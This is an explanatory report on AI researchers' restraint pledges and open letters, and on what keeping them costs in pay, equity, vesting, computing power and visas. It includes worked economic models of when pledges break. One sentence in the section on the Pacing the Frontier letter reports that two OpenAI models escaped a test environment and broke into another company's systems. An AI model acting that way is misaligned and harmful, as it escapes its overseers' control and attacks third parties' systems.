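# Pay, Outside Offers and AI Researchers' Pledges Not to Advance Capabilities

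## What AI researchers have pledged, and what an outside option is

A restraint pledge is a promise by an artificial intelligence (AI) researcher not to do capability work, meaning research or engineering whose main effect is to make AI systems more powerful. The promise may be permanent, last for a set period, or hold until a stated condition is met. Such pledges are part of a wider dispute over frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. A handful of companies build these models, with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the West competing against Chinese firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Some of the people who build them think the work could end very badly. Evan Hubinger wrote in September 2026, while working as a safety researcher at Anthropic, that he saw a greater than 10 per cent chance of AI killing all humans within a decade, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with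 our lives’* (2026).

Companies make promises too. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control by building it, and called on other developers to commit to the same. Such a promise constrains the management of one firm, whereas a researcher's restraint pledge still applies when the researcher changes employers, and the researcher alone bears the consequences of keeping it.

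### Where capability work begins

The definition is hard to apply mainly because of the words "main effect". Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, came largely out of safety research, because its developers wanted models that do what people intend. It also made chatbots far more useful and helped to sell them, so it is unclear whether someone who improved the method was doing safety work or capability work. Tests of dangerous skills raise a similar problem. Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, cites two test suites, CyberGym and ExploitGym, as evidence that AI agents can now find and exploit real software flaws. Such tests alert the public to the danger, but they also give every developer a score to improve.

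Job titles do not settle who does capability work either. A public list of AI company employees who signed a statement in July 2026 includes the head of a team that builds systems for pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training. Almost anyone would call that capability work. The list also includes a network engineer, a recruiter and a public-sector account executive. A laboratory cannot train models without networks and staff, but few people would say that a recruiter's main effect is a more powerful model.

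*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a May 2026 proposal for a collective pledge, comes closest to a working rule. It defines "walking away" as anything other than work to advance AI capabilities, such as taking a holiday or unpaid leave, or coming to the office and refusing every task except safety projects. That is practical, but whoever names the projects decides which ones count as safety work, and an employer can apply that label to a great deal. A stricter rule against holding any job at a frontier laboratory would be easy to check from outside, but it would also bar the safety researchers whom many advocates of restraint most want inside. Anyone who drafts a restraint pledge has to weigh these problems against each other. A loosely worded pledge also lets a signer under pressure reinterpret it without admitting to having broken it.

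### Asking governments to act

AI researchers have signed statements ranging from requests that don't affect their daily work to promises that could end their careers. *Pacing the Frontier* is among the least demanding. Employees of frontier AI companies published it on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

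*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is a few sentences long. Its signers write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is "a real risk" of capabilities outrunning anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They say society may need the option to buy time, but every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing everyone together do not exist. Their one request is that the US government support an international effort to develop what is needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

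Signatures came quickly at first and then slowed sharply. On the first day, Gold (2026) reported more than 1,000 in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, and Stan (2026) gave the exact figure in her headline, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved that evening, in *Pacing the Frontier*, shows that 533 of the 1,134 were from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and a few from smaller firms. On 29 July the site showed 1,171, and the blogger thezvi counted 1,224 in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. By 6 October there were 1,386, according to Diario TI's *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube para pedir límites* (2026). Almost nine in ten of the October signers had signed within two days of the launch, and only 162 more people signed over the next ten weeks, despite alarming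 news about AI agents.

None of these people promised to do anything. Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the statement doesn't call for any company to slow down now. Nor does it call for any signer to stop work. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told her that many of the signers he had talked to "don't want a pause". They want to be able to pause later. Some signers doubt even that. Danny Sawyer of Google, for example, thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. He signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one.

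Signing did not put people in conflict with their employers, at least at the two companies that supplied most of the names. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed, and both companies gave Gold friendly comments. Still, 267 of the first 1,134 signers, nearly a quarter, withheld their names, so some evidently thought signing was risky.

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. That seems to be its value, since more than a thousand insiders now know that their colleagues and rivals share a worry, which matters a good deal to anyone who hopes to organise them. The list is almost no evidence of what the signers would give up, because one who went straight back to training the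 next model broke no promise. The Irish Times reports that by September some AI workers were joking that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed.

Other statements make bolder demands, but their signers can likewise keep any job in the industry. The Statement on Superintelligence (2025) calls for a ban on developing systems that far exceed people at nearly all mental tasks until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public backs it. In October 2026, 463 AI experts from 34 countries called on developers to keep models with advanced hacking skills off the internet by default, according to dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*.

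### Refusing one application

Signers give up more when they make promises about their own conduct. The best-known case among AI researchers concerns lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. In the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018), signers say they will "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of such weapons. The institute, a think tank concerned with risks from powerful technology, launched the pledge on 18 July 2018 at a large AI conference in Stockholm. The Future of Life Institute (2018) counted over 160 organisations and 2,400 individuals at the launch, including Elon Musk and the founders of Google DeepMind. By April 2026 the pledge had 5,218 signatures. Some of the same people had earlier written to the United Nations to ask for new rules, but DSIAC's *Elon Musk,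 Google DeepMind Founders, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018) describes the pledge as the first time they had individually promised not to develop the technology.

The weapons pledge is a real promise that forbids a specific act. What signers give up depends on their work. An academic who studies machine translation gives up nothing by refusing to build weapons, while an engineer at an arms manufacturer would have to find another job. Most AI researchers are in a position much closer to the academic's. The pledge also lets them do general research, including work on perception and planning that a weapons maker could later use. The institute publishes the number of signatures but not what the signers went on to do, so after eight years there is still no test of whether people keep such promises.

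Biologists who use AI have made a comparable promise about how they work. *Over 150 Scientists Commit to Ensure AI Safety in Synthetic Biology Research* reports that more than 150 scientists agreed to buy synthetic DNA for AI-designed proteins only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences, and to revise their commitments "as needed". A laboratory can keep this promise without leaving its field of research, though it may lose some convenience.

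### Walking out, and staying out

Capability work is the main business of a frontier laboratory, so researchers who pledge to stop doing it risk their salaries. A conditional pledge can reduce that risk. Under the May 2026 proposal, nobody walks out until a set number of colleagues at every major laboratory have pledged to do the same. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* proposes a strike on a similar principle, in which staff together refuse to work on a particular dangerous design and ask their counterparts at a rival company whether they would refuse it too. According to the essay, US law bars employers from firing people for striking over workplace conditions. Staff who strike over a safety question with no bearing on their own workplace lose that protection and would be relying on being hard to replace.

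An unconditional personal promise to stay out of capability work is the most demanding commitment, since it binds the signer whatever everyone else does. It is also the least documented. No standing pledge of this kind by AI researchers, with public names and known later careers, has come to light, though people may well have made such promises in private or in small circles that never published a list. The University of Oxford's *Oxford Oath and open letter text* includes a draft oath for people who work on AI, but its passage on technical judgment commits them only to give "serious attention to the moral reasoning these judgements require". Someone could take that oath and still train larger models. The closest parallel is outside AI, where synthetic biologists agreed to halt their own work on "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that living things use.

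Without a list of pledgers to follow, the evidence about AI researchers has to come from resignations. The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that a number of safety staff left major laboratories in the months before September 2026, and that two researchers who had recently left Anthropic and Google DeepMind went public with their concerns in the same week as Jacob Coxon, who had signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July and quit Anthropic on 8 September. Resignations are limited evidence, because a person who quits has not necessarily promised to stay away, and a few months show little about a career. The bigger problem is selection, since newspapers report the researcher who leaves publicly and nobody reports the one who privately resolved to leave and then accepted a retention bonus. Anything like a measured rate of keeping and breaking pledges has to come from other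 professions, where people have faced the same choice between a principle and a better offer and someone has counted the outcomes.

### Outside options and reservation prices

In economics, a person's outside option is the best alternative they have to their present job or commitment. Their reservation price here is the smallest offer for which they would break the pledge.

Mara is an imaginary researcher, and the figures here are illustrative. She earns $150,000 a year at a university and has promised not to do capability work. A frontier laboratory offers her $400,000. That offer is her outside option, and keeping the pledge costs her $250,000 a year. She would refuse anything below $1 million, which is her reservation price. The laboratory's offer is lower than that, so for now she keeps her pledge.

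Now suppose that the laboratory's offer grows by half each year. It reaches $600,000 after one year, $900,000 after two and $1.35 million after three, at which point Mara accepts. Her opinions about AI have not changed at all in the meantime. In general, if the offer starts at W and grows at a rate g, it reaches a fixed reservation price R after t years, where

t = ln(R/W) / ln(1 + g).

When an outside offer grows at a steady rate, a researcher with much stronger conviction keeps a pledge only a little longer, because that time rises with the logarithm of the pay she would hold out for. If Mara had cared twice as much and held out for $2 million, she would have lasted until the fourth year instead of the third.

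The example assumes that offers keep growing and that each person has a fixed price, but offers may stop growing, and prices may change. Some people may have no price at all, in which case R is infinite and the formula never yields a date. If Mara comes to believe that another engineer would do the laboratory's work just as well, refusing will seem more pointless to her, and her price might drop to $500,000, so that she leaves after one year. A penalty would raise her price. If she had agreed to forfeit a large sum for breaking her word, $1 million would no longer be enough to move her. None of the pledges described above includes such a penalty. Signers of the weapons pledge risk some embarrassment, but only if they gave their names.

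Reservation prices are also hard to observe, because nobody sees one until an offer exceeds it. A researcher who has kept a pledge for ten years without a serious offer has shown very little about its strength, and may be quite wrong about his or her own price. Evidence from people the laboratories never tried to hire therefore deserves less weight than evidence from people who were offered a contract.

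Can a promise with no penalty last, then, when the alternative keeps getting better paid? People who have thought about it give roughly five answers:

- High pay wears down any pledge that has nothing but the pledger's resolve behind it, because sooner or later the offer passes almost everyone's reservation price.
- Conviction can outlast high pay, since for some people the work is wrong at any salary that a laboratory would offer.
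- Abstaining changes little whether or not the pledge lasts, because someone else takes the job and the models improve on much the same schedule.
- Employers and funders must pay for restraint, with money, secure jobs or computing power, so that a pledger has less to lose by keeping the promise.
- Researchers should pledge only together, with no one bound until enough others have signed, so that nobody makes the sacrifice alone and for nothing.

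## What keeping a pledge costs in pay, equity and computing power

A researcher who keeps a restraint pledge gives up the difference in pay between the job a laboratory offers and the job she takes instead. Company shares usually make up most of that difference, and their value can multiply while the pledge is still in force. She also loses the use of the laboratory's computers, and if she is a foreigner working in the United States, she may lose the right to stay there.

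### Salary, shares and bonuses at the laboratories

The clearest split between wages and shares comes from the accounts that OpenAI's British subsidiary has to publish. Its staff, who averaged 110 in 2025, cost £258 million, or about £2.3 million each, according to Ingham (2026), in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*. Xataka's *OpenAI ha tenido que hacer públicos sus salarios de Reino Unido* breaks the total down into more than £87 million of wages (about £794,000 per employee), £168 million of share awards (£1.5 million per employee) and £2.8 million of pensions and benefits. The total per employee had more than doubled in a year. These averages include sales, marketing and government affairs staff, who presumably earn much less than the people who build the models.

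OpenAI's share awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025 across a workforce of about 4,000, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee*. That was around 34 times the average at 18 large technology companies in the year before they went public. OpenAI also gave some researchers and engineers a one-off retention bonus in August 2025, worth millions of dollars to a few of them, after Meta had hired more than 20 of OpenAI's staff.

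Anthropic's more recent figures come from its October 2026 prospectus, the disclosure document a company issues before selling shares to the public. The prospectus does not list researchers' pay, but it values the company's restricted stock units, which are promises of shares to employees who stay long enough. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* (2026) reports $23.7 billion of these awards not yet recorded as an expense, plus $2.9 billion that Anthropic would have recorded if it had listed in June. If the 5,300 people employed in September shared that $26.6 billion equally, each would have about $5 million, or $1.25 million for each year of a four-year award. This rough figure uses the shares' value when Anthropic granted them and leaves out stock options, which are worth even more.

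Salaries at Anthropic are small by comparison. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had a base salary of $700,000 from June 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). In 2024 Anthropic advertised an administrative job, mostly managing calendars and expenses, at $140,000 to $190,000, and described equity as a major part of total pay.

The largest pay offers reported in the press date from 2025, when Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, personally recruited for a new research group. Meta reportedly offered one start-up founder $250 million over four years, and it hired the head of Apple's AI models team with a package of more than $200 million. Sam Altman said Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. According to *저커버그가 직접 뛰었다… 애플·오픈AI 핵심인재 끌어모은 메타*, a Korean newspaper article by 이, people at Meta called that an exaggeration, and Lucas Beyer,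 who did move, denied receiving such a bonus. One recruiter quoted there thinks only 1,000 to 2,000 people in the world can build and deploy a large foundation model, so these offers are a poor guide to what most pledgers would be refusing.

Andrew Tulloch joined Meta in 2025 on the biggest package, which the press put at $1.5 billion over six years. In September 2026 he was leaving for Anthropic, according to *Звезду ИИ-отрасли не удержал рекордный контракт на $1,5 млрд* (2026), a Russian report based on The Wall Street Journal. Because Anthropic is also a frontier laboratory, his case is not evidence that people will turn down money to stop capability work.

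### Pay for people who hold back

Universities, charities and government agencies have no shares to give and pay lower salaries. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, advertised technical posts in 2025 at roughly £65,000 to £145,000. OpenAI's average wage in London, before any shares, was more than five times the top of that range. The top salary on the ordinary US federal pay scale was $195,200 in 2025. Professors of computer science at leading American universities typically earn between $150,000 and $300,000, and doctoral students earn a small fraction of that. Pay varies most among safety nonprofits. The best funded pay senior engineers several hundred thousand dollars, while smaller ones pay closer to university rates.

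Some safety jobs are inside AI laboratories and pay laboratory salaries. OpenAI has advertised for a "Head of Preparedness" to work on the risks of its models, at $555,000 a year plus equity. A pledge that rules out only capability work could therefore cost a signer no pay, as long as her employer has safety work for her. If she has promised to stay out of frontier laboratories, she loses the difference between laboratory pay and what she earns elsewhere. What a pledge prohibits can affect a signer's finances more than how long it lasts.

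### Vesting, cliffs and sales before listing

Companies usually grant shares when someone joins, but the employee comes to own them gradually under a vesting schedule, usually over four years. Anyone who leaves keeps the shares that have vested and forfeits the rest. Many schedules begin with a cliff, an initial period, commonly a year, in which nothing vests.

Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, for example, joined in 2024 and received options to buy 14 million shares at $1.30 each, whatever the shares are worth when he buys them. Under his contract, a quarter of the options vested after one year, and the rest vest monthly over the next three. By the end of 2025, 20 months into the 48-month schedule, about 5.8 million had vested. On the same schedule, more than a third of the grant was still unvested when Anthropic listed in November 2026. At the listing price, Rao would have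 forfeited a gain of over $400 million by resigning that day.

If Anthropic dismisses him without cause, or he leaves for "good reason", his contract entitles him to a year's salary and some extra vesting, according to a companion article in Financial Express. Contracts of this kind usually define a good reason as something the employer does, such as cutting the person's pay or rank. An executive who resigned because he had come to think the work was wrong would probably not qualify.

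A rising share price makes leaving more expensive even without a rival offer, because a leaver forfeits unvested shares at their current value. Weinberg, in *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires*, calculates that an employee who received options on $1 million of Anthropic stock in 2024 would now, on average, have about $66 million of stock once it vests. Mara, in the earlier example, gave in only after the outside offer grew. Someone already at a successful laboratory can face the same pressure as a grant she accepted years ago rises in value.

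Vesting cliffs discourage people from leaving in their first months. Jacobs reports in *OpenAI's employee compensation dwarfs every major tech IPO* that OpenAI used to make new staff wait six months before any equity vested, but has dropped that rule. The change made OpenAI a more attractive employer, but it also reduced the equity that staff give up by resigning early.

Vested shares in a private company are hard to turn into cash because there is no open market for them, so staff depend on occasional sales that the company arranges. In 2025 Anthropic offered to buy back up to 20 per cent of the shares held by each current or former employee with at least two years' service, up to a limit of $2 million per person, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. In April 2026 it arranged a larger sale of about 180 million shares at $25.91,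 worth $4.66 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). People who sold in April received less than a third of what the same shares fetched seven months later. Someone who resigned before the listing could easily have held valuable shares but had little money to live on.

### A worked example

The figures here are illustrative. A laboratory offers a researcher a salary of $0.5 million a year and shares worth $8 million, which vest evenly over four years. A nonprofit offers her $0.2 million a year and no shares. If she chooses the nonprofit, she forgoes, before tax,

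4 × (0.5 + 2 − 0.2) = $9.2 million.

If the share price doubles at the start, the shares are worth $4 million a year instead of $2 million, and she forgoes

4 × (0.5 + 4 − 0.2) = $17.2 million.

Now suppose she takes the laboratory job first and later moves to the nonprofit because she has decided to make the pledge or return to it. Her equity vests monthly after a one-year cliff. The table shows how much she gives up over four years, in millions of dollars, compared with staying at the laboratory.

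| When she moves | Share price unchanged | Share price doubled at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Never joins the laboratory | 9.2 | 17.2 |
| After 11 months, with a one-year cliff | 8.9 | 16.9 |
| After 11 months, with no cliff | 7.1 | 13.3 |
| After 12 months | 6.9 | 12.9 |
| After 24 months | 4.6 | 8.6 |

With the cliff, after eleven months at the laboratory she is only $275,000 better off than if she had gone straight to the nonprofit. The twelfth month is worth about $2 million, or $4 million if the price has doubled. A researcher who becomes uneasy in her first autumn therefore has a strong reason to wait until the following summer to leave. After that, she makes about $190,000 a month more than the nonprofit would pay, and no month is an obvious time to leave.

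The calculation covers only four years of pay, although a permanent pledge lasts longer. It also omits the new grants that laboratories often make to people who stay, so it may well be an underestimate. But share prices can fall, and the shares she gave up might turn out to be worth very little.

### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share, raising $81 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*. Anthropic had about 5,300 staff at the end of September, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024.

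Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth…*, puts the staff's combined wealth at $232 billion, or about $44 million each. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* (2026), the calculation multiplies $83 by the 2.8 billion shares covered by outstanding options (1.77 billion) and stock units (1.03 billion) at the end of September. It does not deduct the average of $2.91 per share that option holders must pay, which would lower the total to about $227 billion. It includes unvested awards but leaves out shares that employees already own outright, and it divides the total among current staff even though former staff hold some of the options.

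The press also reported a lower figure of $119 billion. The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires* reports that this covers only options, minus the price of exercising them. The figure is also based on a lower share value, which works out to about $70, because Anthropic calculated it for the end of September. At $83 a share, the gain on the same options would be roughly $142 billion. The lower figure is consistent with the higher one after accounting for the stock units and the difference in share price.

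Estimates of how many people became rich vary more, because the prospectus does not list ordinary employees' holdings. Hill, a marketplace for shares in private companies, and Sacra, a research firm, each built a model from public information, and Reuters could not verify either. Mint gives Hill's counts at three levels of wealth, and Fore cites a separate count by CNBC.

| Source of the estimate | Threshold | People | Holdings counted |
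|---|---|---|---|
| Hill | Over $1 million | About 5,100 | Staff equity, apparently including unvested awards |
| Hill | Over $10 million | About 2,800 | The same |
| Hill | Over $100 million | About 600 | The same, without the founders |
| CNBC | $100 million or more | At least 400 | Early hires |
| Sacra | $1 million or more | About 2,800 | Vested equity only, before tax, including former staff |

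Hill estimates 5,100 millionaires and Sacra 2,800, mainly because they count different holdings. Hill's figure would be 96 per cent of the workforce, more than four-fifths of whom arrived after 2024. Very few of those newcomers can have had time to vest much, so Hill must be including unvested shares. Sacra counts only vested shares and assumes a slightly lower company value of $1.35 trillion. Hill also estimates that 2,800 people have more than $10 million, but the match with Sacra's total is a coincidence. Some staff have pledged shares to charity, with Anthropic matching their gifts, so their personal wealth may be smaller than these estimates.

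The cost of leaving is the equity that has not yet vested. About $46 billion of the gains on options had not vested at the end of September. The stock units, worth some $85 billion at $83 a share, had not met their service condition by the day of the listing. Staff could collect this combined sum of more than $130 billion, or about $25 million per employee, only by continuing to work at Anthropic. A typical recent hire would lose far less than that average, since most of the gains belong to people who joined early.

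IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper* reports that Andrew Benson, Hill's chief executive, said very few people had left Anthropic and that staff understood what they could be giving up. This is consistent with the financial incentive to stay, but people also tend to stay at companies whose work they enjoy and believe in, so low turnover alone cannot show how many are staying for the shares.

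### When Anthropic's staff can sell

After a listing, companies usually bar insiders from selling shares for three to six months, a period called a lock-up. Anthropic instead let its staff sell in stages. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 per cent of their holdings on the first day of trading. They can sell another 35 per cent after the company publishes its 2026 results, which it should do early in 2027.

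After that, most staff will have to use a trading plan, a written commitment to the number of shares, the price and the date of a sale. Mint reports that they can set one up only in a five-day window around each quarter's results. US rules require at least 30 days between making a plan and selling, and Anthropic has extended the wait to 60 days for many staff. Companies normally ask this only of senior executives. An employee who wants money to live on after resigning may therefore have to arrange it months ahead.

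Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* sets out the full schedule from the prospectus, which also covers other shareholders. Up to 316 million shares, worth about $26 billion at $83 a share, were eligible for sale on the first day. The total rises to some 1.6 billion by the 76th day, with up to 1.7 billion more after the annual results and later batches through 2027. These are upper limits, and nobody has to sell. The seven founders' holdings are locked up until Anthropic publishes its third-quarter results for 2027 or a year has passed, whichever comes first, except for 29 per cent that they can release earlier. Each founder also planned to sell about 3.4 million shares in the offering, worth some $280 million at the final price.

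The staged releases apply to both current and former employees. People who resign can still sell their vested shares, so the lock-up delays their money but does not make leaving more expensive. They do lose their unvested shares. Once people can sell, the money might pay for a long time away from the industry.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until 2024, people who left OpenAI could lose even their vested equity. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox in May of that year that the company asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise it or mention that the agreement existed, and that its documents allowed it to cancel the vested equity of people who refused. Someone who quits because she thinks the work is dangerous often wants to explain why, and under these terms doing so could have cost her that equity.

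Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI's governance team that April, refused to sign. He said the equity he expected to lose was about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. His decision is one of the few public examples of a researcher accepting a stated financial loss to act on a concern about AI, but he did so to keep his freedom to speak and had made no pledge about what work he would do.

Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the clause should not have been in its documents. Later that month the company told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity, and it released them from their promises not to criticise it, except where the promise was mutual. In June it said former staff could take part in its share sales on the same terms as current staff, which mattered because equity that cannot be sold can be worth little in practice.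 In July whistleblowers complained to the US securities regulator that OpenAI's agreements had discouraged staff from reporting concerns to the authorities. OpenAI's changes removed a penalty for speaking out, but departing staff still lost their unvested shares, as they do at almost every technology company.

### Computing power

Large AI experiments need thousands of specialised chips. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing in 2025 and more than that in the first half of 2026, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The 2026 spending comes to at least $1.4 million per employee in six months, although much of it went to serving customers. The company has also committed to $900.9 billion of long-term purchases and leases, mostly for computing, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026).

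Universities work on a smaller scale. In a 2024 paper, *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed academic researchers and measured how long it would take to train known models on the chips academics have. They found that four chips could reproduce a model with a billion parameters in 18 days. The original developers used 64 chips for three days, so the smaller setup took six times as long but used less than half the total chip time. This is encouraging for small models, but frontier models are far larger. Researchers can also pool their computing power. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre built a language model, Apertus, and published it along with its data and code. They did not design it to compete with the frontier laboratories.

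A pledger cannot easily pay for the missing computing power herself. At an illustrative price of $2.50 an hour per chip, running eight chips all year costs about $175,000, nearly all of the nonprofit salary in the worked example.

How much a researcher loses without a laboratory's computing power depends on the research. Someone who has given up making models more powerful doesn't need the computers that capability work requires. The loss affects safety research that depends on the largest models, such as studying how a dangerous behaviour develops during training, because outsiders usually see only the finished model. Theorists and people who study small models lose much less. Researchers who could do useful safety work only inside a laboratory may find that work harder to give up than the pay, because it is the work they care about.

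### Publishing, standing and visas

Leaving for a university can give researchers more freedom to publish, since frontier laboratories keep much of their research secret. *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) cites studies in which industrial research jobs that allowed publication attracted people at salaries about 20 per cent lower than similar jobs that did not. In the worked example, 20 per cent of the whole laboratory package would be $0.5 million a year, well short of the $2.3 million gap. Even this may be an overestimate, since nobody knows whether people who earn millions would give up the same share of their pay for the right to publish.

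A pledger's professional standing may also suffer. People who build large models learn which data to discard and which experiments failed, and most of that never appears in papers. A researcher who leaves loses touch with this knowledge, and her expertise soon goes out of date. Many of her potential colleagues are also leaving universities for industry. Sanders and Schneier report a model, based on nearly seven million papers, in which highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the next year than ten-year veterans with average citations. This compares two extremes, so it exaggerates the effect of either youth or citations alone, but universities are clearly losing many of the young researchers whom the laboratories most want.

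Foreign staff in the United States also face a deadline. Someone on an H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after a job ends to find a new sponsor, change to another status or leave the country, or less if their authorised stay runs out sooner. Universities are easier to move to than most employers because they are exempt from the annual limit on new H-1B visas, and someone who already holds one from a company can normally transfer it. An application for permanent residence is harder to move because a new employer often has to repeat much of the process, although the applicant may keep their place in the queue.

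Wealth does not extend the 60-day grace period. A researcher with $10 million of vested shares could afford to stop working for years, but if she were on an H-1B, she would need another sponsor or another legal basis to stay in the United States, and a small nonprofit may never have sponsored a visa. A colleague with the same shares and American citizenship could resign and take as long as she liked to decide what to do next.

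## The view that high pay wears down any unsupported pledge

A researcher who signs a pledge has to turn down every job offer that would break it. Over several years, the best offer she receives therefore matters more than the average one, and it may be several times larger. People who hold this view conclude that a pledge lasts only until someone makes an unusually good offer, unless an employer or funder backs it with money, job protection or computing power.

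Some well-known refusals turned out to be temporary. In August 2025 TechSpot's *AI engineers reject Meta's $1.5 billion offers* described staff at Thinking Machines who had turned Meta down, some out of loyalty to their mission and a dislike of using breakthrough technology mainly to sell advertising. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the company, refused Meta's offer but joined Meta months later, according to TNW's *Andrew Tulloch, Meta's star AI recruit, is leaving*. In the spring of 2026 Meta hired five of the founding members. Nobody has disclosed what Tulloch accepted, and Meta disputes the sum reported for its first offer, so a better offer may not be what changed his mind. He had also made no promise to avoid capability work, so his case shows only that a sincere refusal can be temporary.

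### A model of repeated offers

A simple model, with illustrative figures, shows how much difference repeated offers make. Suppose laboratories make a researcher L offers a year on average, at random times. Every offer is worth at least m, and the chance that an offer exceeds a larger sum R is (m/R)^a. A higher a makes large offers rarer. With a = 1.5, offers above $10 million are about a third as common as offers above $5 million.

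Let R be her reservation price. Offers large enough to break the pledge then arrive at an average rate of L(m/R)^a a year. If each offer is independent of the others, the chance that none of that size arrives in T years is

P = exp(−L (m/R)^a T).

Suppose a researcher gets two offers a year for three years, each a four-year package, and would break her pledge for $5 million, or $1.25 million a year. If the smallest offer is $1 million, about one offer in eleven is high enough to make her break it, and she has a 58 per cent chance of keeping the pledge for the three years. The average offer is only $3 million, so someone who looked only at the average would expect her to refuse every offer.

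| Smallest offer | Reservation price | Average offer | Keeps the pledge 3 years | Keeps it 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $5 million | $3 million | 58% | 17% |
| $3 million | $5 million | $9 million | 6% | Under 0.1% |
| $3 million | $10 million | $9 million | 37% | 4% |
| $1 million | $10 million | $3 million | 83% | 53% |

Only the ratio of her reservation price to the smallest offer matters, so if laboratories triple all their offers, she has to triple her price to be as likely to keep her word. Doubling her price makes the pledge last 2.8 times as long on average. Stronger conviction helps her more than it helped Mara because her offers vary but do not grow. If they also grow by half each year, as Mara's did, the 58 per cent in the first row falls to 22 per cent.

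The results depend heavily on the assumption that offers are independent. Laboratories probably agree roughly on what a researcher is worth, so someone whose first offer is $2 million is likely to get a second of about that size. If all the offers to one person were identical, her chance of lasting three years would be 91 per cent in the first row and 54 per cent in the second. The true figure presumably lies between the two calculations, which in the second row is between 6 and 54 per cent.

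Nobody outside the laboratories can measure L, m or a, because companies do not publish their offers and people who decline seldom mention it. Turnover gives a rough idea of how busy the market is. Huxiu's *AI人才天价薪酬背后* (2026), a Chinese article on AI pay, reports that Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. It also puts the median tenure of Anthropic's researchers at 0.8 years, but a company that has grown as fast as Anthropic would have a short median tenure even if nobody left. Both figures count only people who accepted an offer. The rate also varies from person to person. In the study that Sanders and Schneier cite, young, highly cited academics were especially likely to move to industry. They probably get more and better offers than their colleagues, and their absence would presumably matter more to a laboratory.

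### Lower pay for people who keep their word

A researcher who keeps her pledge may still earn less because of it. Employees often win a raise by showing their employer a rival's offer, but this works only if the employer believes they might accept it. If a researcher has publicly pledged not to do capability work, her employer can ignore a laboratory's offer of such work.

Rival offers can be worth a great deal to people who stay where they are, but a pledger can't use them to raise her own pay. Infobae's *Cuánto gana un empleado de OpenAI en Reino Unido* (2026) attributes the doubling of average pay at OpenAI's British subsidiary in 2025 to Meta's attempts to hire OpenAI's staff, although a rising share price may explain part of the increase. Offers can also raise other offers. ByteDance's model team, Seed, tries to pay 50 per cent more than its rivals when a researcher already has offers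 from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a person familiar with the team cited in World Journal's *這些行業年薪百萬不少見 中國公司更開「高50%」搶人才*.

Economists often describe pay bargaining with the formula w = o + b(v − o), where w is the employee's pay, o is her outside option, v is her worth to her employer, and b is her share of the difference between v and o. Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that a researcher is worth $600,000 a year to a nonprofit and gets half of the difference. If she might accept a laboratory's offer of $500,000, she earns $550,000 at the nonprofit. If she has ruled out the laboratory and her next best job is a university post at $200,000, she earns $400,000. Her pledge costs her $150,000 a year, even if she would never have taken the laboratory job.

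The loss of bargaining power is smaller for many real pledgers. Government institutes and universities often have fixed pay scales, and many nonprofits could not come close to a laboratory's offer even if the researcher threatened to leave. The effect should be strongest for safety staff inside laboratories, whose employers can afford to match a rival's offer. But they can still threaten to join another laboratory's safety team, unless they have also pledged not to. A researcher could also hide her pledge and keep using outside offers as a bluff, but then nobody would notice if she broke it.

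Lower pay also makes the pledge harder to keep. If a researcher's reservation price depends on how much better off an offer would make her, each raise she doesn't get lowers it a little.

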